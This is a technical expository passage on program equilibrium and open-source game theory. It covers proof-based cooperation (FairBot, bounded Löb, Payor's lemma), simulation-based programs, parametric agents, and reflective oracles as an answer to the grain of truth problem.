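Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot needs the stronger system because if PA proved that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it would in effect prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would therefore defect against FairBot and its own copies.

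### Computing a match mechanically

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, can prove about the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents, so one can write its rule as a formula of provability logic. If p stands for "the opponent cooperates with me" and q for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", FairBot's rule is □p and PrudentBot's is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). The second part of PrudentBot's rule means "PA+1 proves ¬q", because ¬□⊥ is the consistency axiom that PA+1 adds to PA.

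When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other only inside a box. A theorem about the logic GL guarantees that such a pair of formulas has exactly one solution. One can find it by evaluating the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. Each level depends only on those below it, so the calculation is not circular. After finitely many levels the moves stop changing, and these final moves are what the programs actually do. In the table, C means "cooperates" and D means "defects".

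| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The last row takes longest to settle. CooperateBot always satisfies □p, so PrudentBot's move depends on □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). At level 1, this condition depends only on level 0, where □⊥ is true and ¬□⊥ → ¬q therefore holds whatever CooperateBot does. At level 2, it also depends on level 1, where □⊥ is false and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The condition therefore fails, and PrudentBot defects from level 2 on.

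Modal agents respond only to an opponent's behaviour, so changes to the opponent's code that don't affect its behaviour make no difference. CliqueBot compares source code, and is therefore not a modal agent. It is also hard for a modal agent to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without a test like PrudentBot's, which checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent looks only at the opponent's move against itself, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The agent's formula gives the same result for CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with CooperateBot too.

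Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which some modal agent is the best but did not find one. If two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some other modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, so either could do worse against a third agent because of how it plays against others. Slower versions of FairBot demand proofs in ever stronger systems, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any version that is slow enough. In games with several acceptable outcomes, programs like FairBot can make these outcomes reachable, but the players still have to bargain over which one to choose.

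### Proofs of at most k symbols

No computer can run FairBot as defined so far, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. Critch proved this for FairBot in 2016.

Critch's version, FairBotₖ, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Most people expect two such programs to defect, because proving that one cooperates seems to require proving that the other finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on, which can't fit into k symbols. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% predicted defection after discussing the question in small groups for five minutes.

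Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let S be the proof system. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". By the theorem, if S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. FairBotₖ meets the condition because it is defined to cooperate if it finds a proof.

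The proof is short enough for the programs to find because it covers all large values of k together. Its main part has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing down k, which takes about log k symbols. Writing down a budget of a trillion symbols, for example, takes 40 binary digits. The length of the proof grows like log k while the budget grows like k, so the proof fits within the budget once k is large enough.

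Critch's argument, like Armstrong's 2013 probabilistic version of Löb's proof, has to account for each use of the derivability conditions. In Armstrong's version, D3 weakened the probability inside the box, so the last steps no longer matched. In Critch's, D3 becomes □ₖφ → □ₘ□ₖφ, where m is the length needed to verify a proof of k symbols. The inner bound stays the same, and the limit on proof length leaves enough room for m. Löb's theorem therefore still holds when proof length is limited, but not when proofs are replaced with probabilities.

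Critch also proved that two different programs with different budgets cooperate if both budgets are above some threshold. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must allow extra symbols for opponents with longer code.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues call this kind of program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks nicer because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. They defect because the bounded Löb theorem applies to "two CUPODs defect" just as it does to "two DUPOCs cooperate".

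Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They rejected an argument from symmetry for this outcome, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. The argument was that the two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves, and that DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

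Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, made the argument valid by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Their system S is PA with two new symbols, one for each move. The only new axiom, which they include in both possible orders, states that one of the symbols is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. A program's ordinary code number wouldn't change when the two symbols are swapped, so they built names for programs out of these symbols. Swapping the symbols in a program's name then gives the name of its mirror image.

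The match between DUPOC and CUPOD then works out as follows, with the same k for both.

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof in S gives another proof in S with the same number of symbols.
2. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. The exchange turns such a proof into a proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which is what CUPOD is looking for. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
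3. If both succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. This can't happen, because S is sound and DUPOC is therefore unexploitable.
4. So both searches fail. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k, including small ones. It settles the question for S, but the 2022 objection still applies to proof systems in which one move is easier to reason about than the other.

Duclaux and colleagues also refuted one of the 2022 paper's examples. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Once k is large enough, it defects against every program, including CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had thought it easy to see that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

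1. Suppose S has a proof, a few symbols shorter than k, that DIMCID defects.
2. Then S can prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" within k symbols, because the "if" part is false.
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. So if a short enough proof that DIMCID defects exists, DIMCID does defect. S can verify this reasoning, so by the bounded Löb theorem it proves that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does.

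The mistake is easy to make because the rule sounds like it tests how the opponent would respond to cooperation. As in the five-and-ten problem, a logical "if" sentence can be true simply because the agent won't take the action it mentions.

### Proving that a search fails

When two FairBots meet, each only has to prove that the other's search succeeds. When PrudentBot meets FairBot, it must also prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that a search fails is much harder with a limited budget than proving that one succeeds.

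Suppose a program looks for a proof in S of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and S would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and the program defects because its search fails. Its defection is therefore a fact that S can't prove within k symbols.

In 2014, PrudentBot avoided the difficulty by using PA+1, but a bounded PrudentBot with the same budget as FairBotₖ can't avoid it this way. If it could complete its test, S would have a proof of about k symbols that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this for all proofs of up to n symbols takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If they aren't, the bounded PrudentBot defects against FairBotₖ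 and against its own copies once k is large. A much larger budget for this one test might help, because S can always prove the claim by checking every string of up to k symbols, but that proof would be exponentially long in k.

So the 2014 claim that the theorems carry over to limited proof searches remains unproved for PrudentBot when both programs have equal budgets. In 2022, Critch and colleagues had already doubted that existing logic was enough to construct a bounded version of every modal agent.

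Duclaux and colleagues formalised their theory in Lean 4. For large k, they determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself. The other nine depend on whether S can prove that a search fails within the same budget. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covers modal agents with unlimited searches. The new formalisation has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI models, and well over half of them show that S can verify its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem.

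### The guarantee and the missing number

The guarantee for programs like FairBot applies to two programs that can read each other's code and share a sound proof system S. Each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in S, within its budget, that the other cooperates with it. S must be able to prove that both programs follow this rule, write numbers compactly and verify its own proofs efficiently enough. The programs then cooperate whenever both budgets exceed a certain threshold, even if their code and budgets differ. No opponent can exploit either program, whatever that program's budget.

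A program's behaviour can be hard to establish even when its code is readable. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general procedure can verify what an arbitrary program will do. FairBotₖ defects whenever it finds no proof, so it also defects against programs that would have cooperated but whose code is too complex for it to find a proof within k symbols.

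The theorems also don't give the smallest proof-length limit at which the programs cooperate. Levine poses a related open problem, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of P can need if "if P is provable, then P" has a proof of k symbols. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to choose the limit. As a first step, Levine suggests taking two specific programs and a weak proof system, and finding by computer the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

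Even a modest threshold could be impractical for a program that tries every string in alphabetical order, since two symbols already give more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100. But the theorems don't depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues observe that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof of cooperation first. The researchers conjecture that with a good search method, two copies of DUPOC could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They leave open how much the two programs' code could then differ.

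## What remains of that cooperation without full proofs

FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Most agents would have to use a probability instead, and two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which fails for probabilities. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a 2017 proposal, describes this as a drawback of moving to logical inductors and reflective oracles. The move partly overcame the Löbian obstacle, but it also removed the cooperation that depended on Löb's theorem.

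### Acting on a probability above one half

Suppose two programs, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma every day and consult the same logical inductor. A cooperates on day n if the price of "B cooperates on day n" is above 50 cents, and B follows the same rule about A.

Both programs cooperate if both prices are near $1 and defect if both are near $0, and the prices are accurate in either case. No trader can profit by correcting them, so nothing forces the programs to cooperate. A trader that starts with most of the market's money and always bets on defection can keep both programs defecting forever, and it wins its bets.

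Self-reference alone doesn't cause this. Take a program that goes left exactly when the inductor gives it less than a 60% chance of going left. As with the liar-like sentences about their own prices, the price approaches the threshold, here 60 cents. This is the only stable price because the program acts against the prediction, whereas A and B have two stable prices because they act in line with it.

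Forced exploration doesn't help either. If each program also cooperates whenever its own predicted chance of cooperating falls below 5%, the bad prices rise to about 5 cents, still far below 50 cents.

An opponent can also exploit the rule by using the 60% trick to cooperate on about 60% of days without any detectable pattern. A then always cooperates and averages 1.2 points, while the opponent averages 2.4.

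NicerBot, a program designed for reflective oracles, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it expects of its opponent. Two programs, A and B, can follow a similar rule using a logical inductor. A cooperates if the price of "A cooperates" is less than the price of "B cooperates" plus 5 cents, and B does the same with the roles reversed. Whichever sentence is cheaper on a given day is then true, so traders push its price towards $1. The other sentence's price is at least as high, so both prices approach $1, and both programs cooperate on every sufficiently late day.

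However, as *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out, NicerBot isn't a best response to itself. If NicerBot adds 5 percentage points, an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time still gets full cooperation and averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05.

The proposal solves this by giving each player a longer prediction, written as a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter is a sample of what the opponent will do, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, and so on. A probabilistic FairBot copies the first letter, or cooperates if the string is empty. It cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates more often than its opponent. A probabilistic PrudentBot also exploits CooperateBot by checking the first few letters for particular patterns.

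These programs need an outside device to supply accurate strings. One commenter objected that real agents would have to work out the predictions themselves and prove that their opponent follows the same scheme. If they can use Löb's theorem for that, they might as well use it to cooperate directly.

### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma by James Payor:

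If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma then applies to any group that cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness, which is the assumption that PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x.

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is true whatever x is.
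2. By D1 and D2, PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. With the assumption, this gives PA ⊢ □x → x.
4. By D1, PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
5. With the assumption again, PA ⊢ x.

The proof doesn't need D3 or a specially constructed sentence like the one in Löb's proof. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof of cooperation that first proves Löb's theorem.

To use the lemma, let E be "everyone cooperates", and let each agent cooperate if it can prove □E → E. The assumption then holds with E in place of x, so everyone cooperates.

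A commenter pointed out that an agent following this rule would also cooperate if it could prove that E has no proof, because the "if" part of □E → E would then be false. This can't happen in provability logic, since a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence lacks a proof. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □E → E only if it proves E, so an agent that follows the rule cooperates only when everyone else does.

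The discussion also shows that a two-player form of the rule makes the same choices as FairBot. Payor followed Critch's post with several related programs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. He later added that these programs might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

### The lemma with probabilities

Now let □x mean "x has probability above 90%". Applying D2 then lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%, because the errors add up as they did in Armstrong's argument. Demski observes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that Payor's proof doesn't need the full D2. In step 2, x logically implies □x → x, and a sentence is always at least as probable as one that implies it, so the threshold stays at 90%. Löb's proof can't avoid the full D2 in this way. Demski left open whether a system that reasons about its own probabilities can consistently obey all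 the rules one would want.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues obeys the rules the lemma needs. In Kumar's version, each agent has its own threshold, and e is the highest threshold. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates. An agent cooperates if it assigns the statement "if E has probability above e, then E" a probability above its own threshold. If every agent follows this rule, everyone cooperates.

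Kumar's proof treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as equivalent. Demski replied that they aren't, because the 2013 system gives probability 1 to the sentence "my probability is below 1", which is false and unprovable. Kumar later called the framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions. Also, no program can calculate the 2013 system's probabilities.

A logical inductor avoids both problems, and a version of the argument works there. Let E now be "A and B both cooperate on day n", and let S be the sentence "if the price of E is above 90 cents, then E". Each program cooperates if S costs more than 80 cents. On late days there are two cases:

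- E costs less than 85 cents. The inductor's estimates of its own current prices are accurate by then, so it is nearly certain that the "if" part of S is false. S therefore costs almost $1.
- E costs 85 cents or more. Since E implies S, S costs at least about as much.

Both programs cooperate in either case. Mutual defection no longer confirms itself, because expecting it makes S nearly certain.

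The same thing happens when B always defects. The probability of E goes to 0, S becomes nearly certain, and A cooperates with a defector on every late day. This is the oddity the commenter noticed, and it is now harmful. PA can never rule out a proof of E, but an agent with accurate beliefs about its own probabilities can easily tell that it doesn't expect E.

Replacing S with "if the price of 'A cooperates' is above 90 cents, then B cooperates" helps only a little. Against a constant defector, A then cooperates when its own predicted chance of cooperating is below 90% and defects when it is above, so it cooperates on about 90% of days. A could instead cooperate only when the price of E is high. That would protect it from constant defectors, but mutual defection would again be self-confirming.

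In 2025, Demski still thought Payor's lemma was the more promising starting point. *Comparing Payor and Löb* notes that cooperation by Löb's theorem can depend on whether programs use PA or PA+1, which shouldn't matter to agents that are confident in both. But Critch's rule works only if someone has already defined what counts as cooperating, and Demski hadn't found a general decision procedure to replace it. In May 2026, the LessWrong wiki's entry *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as only a possibility.

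### Running the opponent

Programs could also run each other instead of looking for proofs, if they had a way to stop. Caspar Oesterheld described one in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), using a program called ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05 this is 19, or 20 runs including the original program, and about one match in 170 needs 100 or more simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate with certainty.

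An opponent that always defects gets 3 points with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1, when it would have got 2 by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1.1 + 0.9p, so even a little defection lowers its average. NicerBot lacks this property because it adds a fixed 5 percentage points to p. ε-grounded FairBot adds only 5% of the difference between p and 1, so it cooperates fully only if the opponent does. The drawback is that it averages 0.95 against a constant defector, slightly less than the 1 it could have had by defecting.

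Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Other strategies that depend only on the last move can become programs in the same way, and remain as exploitable as in the repeated game.

A program that only runs its opponent is unaffected by how the opponent's code is written. Simulation also works on programs that are too opaque for proofs, such as large neural networks. ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot copies it. PA also proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof FairBot needs.

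It also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave a reason not to regret this. A clever opponent might choose at random whether to submit CooperateBot, or a second program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, or further programs built on the same pattern. A program that defected against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. Filan replied that people do submit careless programs to tournaments, and Oesterheld agreed that exploiting those usually makes sense there. The hard part of exploiting them is finding out whether an opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, since there is no defecting version of the program to run the opponent against.

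### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend well to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would usually simulate two more, so new simulations would start faster than earlier ones finished.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. These runs have lower counts, so the process ends. The program can now respond to a whole simulated history instead of a single move. It must store its simulation results,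 because repeating the simulations would make its average running time infinite when ε is small.

If all the players receive the same random list, these programs can sustain almost any outcome that programs like CliqueBot can. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. For any achievable average payoffs that give every player more than this, some set of these programs forms an equilibrium with those payoffs. The programs must use the same ε and the same random list, and they may have to punish a player for using private random numbers. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but the theory no longer predicts what they will do.

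If each player has only its own private list, the players can't reach some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the gold while the others cooperate gets 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a thief.

Suppose the first pirate steals with probability ¾. The other two simulate the first pirate using their own random numbers, so each detects a theft with probability at most ¾, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. They therefore both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate averages 10¾, and still gets more than 10 if the others punish by stealing too. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the first pirate can base the decision to steal on a random number that stays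 the same in all the simulations one opponent runs. Equal sharing is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs.

This problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this form, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. For other games, Cooper and colleagues show that more general simulation-based programs can sustain some further outcomes, but without shared random numbers they can't sustain every outcome that comparing source code can. Nobody has determined exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

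### Agents described by adjustable numbers

Machine-learning systems are usually described by long lists of numbers, or parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study players of this kind. In their simplest model, each player has one parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and the first player cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

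The second player's probability has the same form with the parameters exchanged. The number γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. Each player starts near 0 and repeatedly adjusts their own parameter in whichever direction increases their payoff.

A small increase in θ₁ raises the first player's probability of cooperating, and raises the second player's by γ times as much. Per unit of probability, the first change lowers the first player's score by 1 point and the second raises it by 2. So the players start learning to cooperate if γ is above ½, and to defect if it is below. In simulations, the switch happened close to this predicted value.

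This threshold applies only near the starting point. To check that full cooperation is an equilibrium, Todorov and colleagues fix one player's parameter at its maximum and test whether the other player's payoff keeps rising as that player's parameter increases to its maximum. With weaker coupling, full cooperation can fail this test.

They also let a small neural network learn how much each player should depend on the other. Players that started with enough dependence came to cooperate, but those that started with none didn't do so reliably.

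The model's main limitation is that it assumes the dependence that FairBot's designer has to choose. When γ is above 0, no player can ignore the other's parameter, as DefectBot would. In the neural experiments that reached cooperation, the starting value corresponded to γ = 1.5, so a player's parameter initially affected the opponent's behaviour more than the player's own. In the model, selfish learners can come to cooperate once they depend on each other strongly enough, but the failures from a start with no dependence suggest that they may not develop that dependence by themselves.

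### What each replacement keeps

Of these replacements, ε-grounded FairBot keeps the most in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives up only a little protection. The table's rows for logical inductors describe behaviour on sufficiently late days, and no theorem establishes when those days begin.

| Method | Cooperates with its own kind | Against a constant defector | Effect of rewording the opponent | Cost |
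| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot with limited proofs | Always, if the budgets are large enough | Always defects | None, if a short enough proof still exists | A proof search of unknown length |
| Inductor, price above 50 cents | Possibly | Defects | None in the limit | Impractically slow |
| Inductor, NicerBot's rule with 5 cents | Yes | Cooperates on about 5% of days | None in the limit | Impractically slow |
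| Inductor, Payor's rule for groups | Yes | Cooperates | None in the limit | Impractically slow |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Always | Cooperates with probability ε | None | About 1/ε runs on average |
| Adjustable parameters | Depends on γ and the starting point | The model excludes such a player if γ is above 0 | The model has no code to reword | Full access to the other's parameters |

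## Predicting agents as powerful as oneself

ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent and usually just copies what it sees. An agent that looks for the best reply to its opponent has a harder problem, because the opponent may be looking for the best reply to it.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 point if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher gets 1 point if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each can read the other's code. If both predicted perfectly, the matcher would copy the mismatcher's choice and the mismatcher would do the opposite of the matcher's, but no pair of choices satisfies both. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever finishes, doesn't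 help. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other programs that have one.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability ½. This does not explain why a player would follow an equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, mention a player of rock, paper, scissors whose opponent has usually chosen rock. That player might sensibly choose paper instead of randomising.

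A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponents might follow. It revises these probabilities as the game goes on and always makes the move with the highest expected payoff. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow.

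It is hard to ensure that a player's beliefs allow for the strategies its opponents actually use, because the opponents are also choosing best replies. If a player considers some class of strategies possible, the best reply to a mixture of them usually falls outside the class, so an opponent who reasons the same way is doing something the player has ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

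The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives one small example of a class of strategies that contains its own best replies. The grim strategy gₜ cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that its opponent follows some grim strategy does best to cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect forever, which is itself a grim strategy.

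Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit for tat is added to this class, a player's best reply can fall outside it. Suppose a player defects because it expects its opponent to defect in the same round, but the opponent cooperates, and the player concludes that it is probably facing tit for tat. If the player goes back to cooperating, it loses 1 point in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates, but gains 1 point in every round after that. A patient player therefore goes back. No strategy in the class plays this way, because a grim strategy would never return to cooperation and tit for tat wouldn't have defected first.

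One could add the missing strategy to the class, but then the opponent has to give it some probability too. That changes the opponent's best reply, and the new reply may also be missing from the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) says that a solution needs a fixed point, which is a class that already contains the best agents defined over it. The class of all strategies does not work, because it is too large for a prior to give every member a positive probability.

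### Why AIXI can't predict its equals

The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000), fails this test. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It weights the possible programs as Solomonoff's predictor does, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

To predict its environment, AIXI has to take account of infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing anything. No program can do that, so AIXI is uncomputable. But it considers only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains a second AIXI.

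Even when every agent's computing power is limited, two agents of equal power still can't comprehend each other. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* observes that if an agent's prior covers all environments up to some level of complexity, the agent itself is always more complex than that.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution is another imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins, and it may also consult the oracle. For programs that are certain to finish and output 0 or 1, the rules are as follows:

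- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

A program can find M's probability to any desired precision by querying one fraction after another. The probabilistic logic of 2013 avoided the liar paradox through a similar concession.

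The obvious threat is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program L queries the oracle about whether L itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose q is above ½. Then L outputs 1 with probability below ½, so the oracle must always answer no. This makes q equal to 0, a contradiction.
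2. Suppose q is below ½. Then L outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle must always answer yes. This makes q equal to 1, again a contradiction.
3. Suppose q is exactly ½. Then L outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle may answer at random, and answering yes half the time breaks no rule.

If L asked about 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and L would output 1 with probability 0.3.

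### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, not just for L. The proof that such an oracle exists uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem as the 2013 paper.

1. Let Q be a table that lists, for every question (M, p), a probability that the oracle answers yes. Let V be a table that lists, for every program M, a probability that it outputs 1. At first these can be any numbers from 0 to 1. The set of all pairs (Q, V) is convex and compact.
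2. For each pair, let f(Q, V) be the set of corrected pairs (Q′, V′). The entry Q′(M, p) must be 1 if V(M) is above p and 0 if V(M) is below p, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. V′(M) follows from M's first step. If M starts by tossing a fair coin, for example, V′(M) is the average of V's entries for the two programs that M can turn into. If M starts by consulting the oracle, V′(M) is a weighted average, with the weights taken from Q.
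3. f(Q, V) always has at least one member. It is also convex, because the rules either fix an entry or leave it free.
4. Suppose that a sequence of pairs approaches (Q, V) and that their corrections approach (Q′, V′). If V(M) is above p, then from some point on the approaching values are above p too, so the corrected answers are all 1, and so is their limit. The other rules carry over in the same way, so (Q′, V′) belongs to f(Q, V).
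5. By the fixed-point theorem, some pair is one of its own corrections. For programs that are certain to finish, V then gives the true probabilities when they run with the oracle described by Q, and Q gives answers that obey the rules.

Step 4 requires that the oracle be free to answer either way when the probability equals p. If it had to answer no in that case, a sequence of probabilities could approach p from above with the answer yes every time. In the limit, the probability would equal p and the answer would still be yes, which would break the rule.

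Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary argument for a finite list of questions, provided that the programs on the list consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times. They construct a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers, so any method for finding equilibria also finds the answers.

### From best replies to equilibrium

Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent has a program that simulates what each action would lead to, including what any other agents would do. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected payoffs of actions 0 and 1. The agent can't estimate them by running the simulation many times and averaging the results, because the simulated agents might do the same, and the simulations would never finish.

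The agent can, however, write a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. Each agent asks only one question, so the simulations always end.

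In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose the matcher chooses it with probability x and the mismatcher with probability y. For the matcher, u₁ is y and u₀ is 1 − y, so E outputs 1 with probability y. The matcher therefore chooses heads if y is above ½ and tails if y is below ½. The mismatcher's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, so the mismatcher chooses heads if x is below ½ and tails if x is above ½. Only x = y = ½ is consistent with both, which is the Nash equilibrium.

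Fallenstein and colleagues proved this in general. If all the players in a game choose their best replies through the same reflective oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The theory doesn't treat players specially, since each is part of the world that the others simulate. But the theorem assumes that every agent already has a correct model of what its own actions would cause, so it doesn't address the problem of what would follow from an action the agent won't take.

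### Learning who the other players are

These agents know the game and can query the oracle about each other's programs. Leike and colleagues studied agents that have to learn, which raises the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute.

Some programs in such a class may never halt. The oracle can divide their missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion, so every program yields a complete set of predictions. A program with access to the oracle can then compute a Bayesian mixture of the whole class and find a best policy for that mixture by the method just described. The class therefore contains worlds inhabited by Bayesian agents who hold beliefs about the class itself, and a version of AIXI defined over the class can assign positive probability to agents as powerful as itself.

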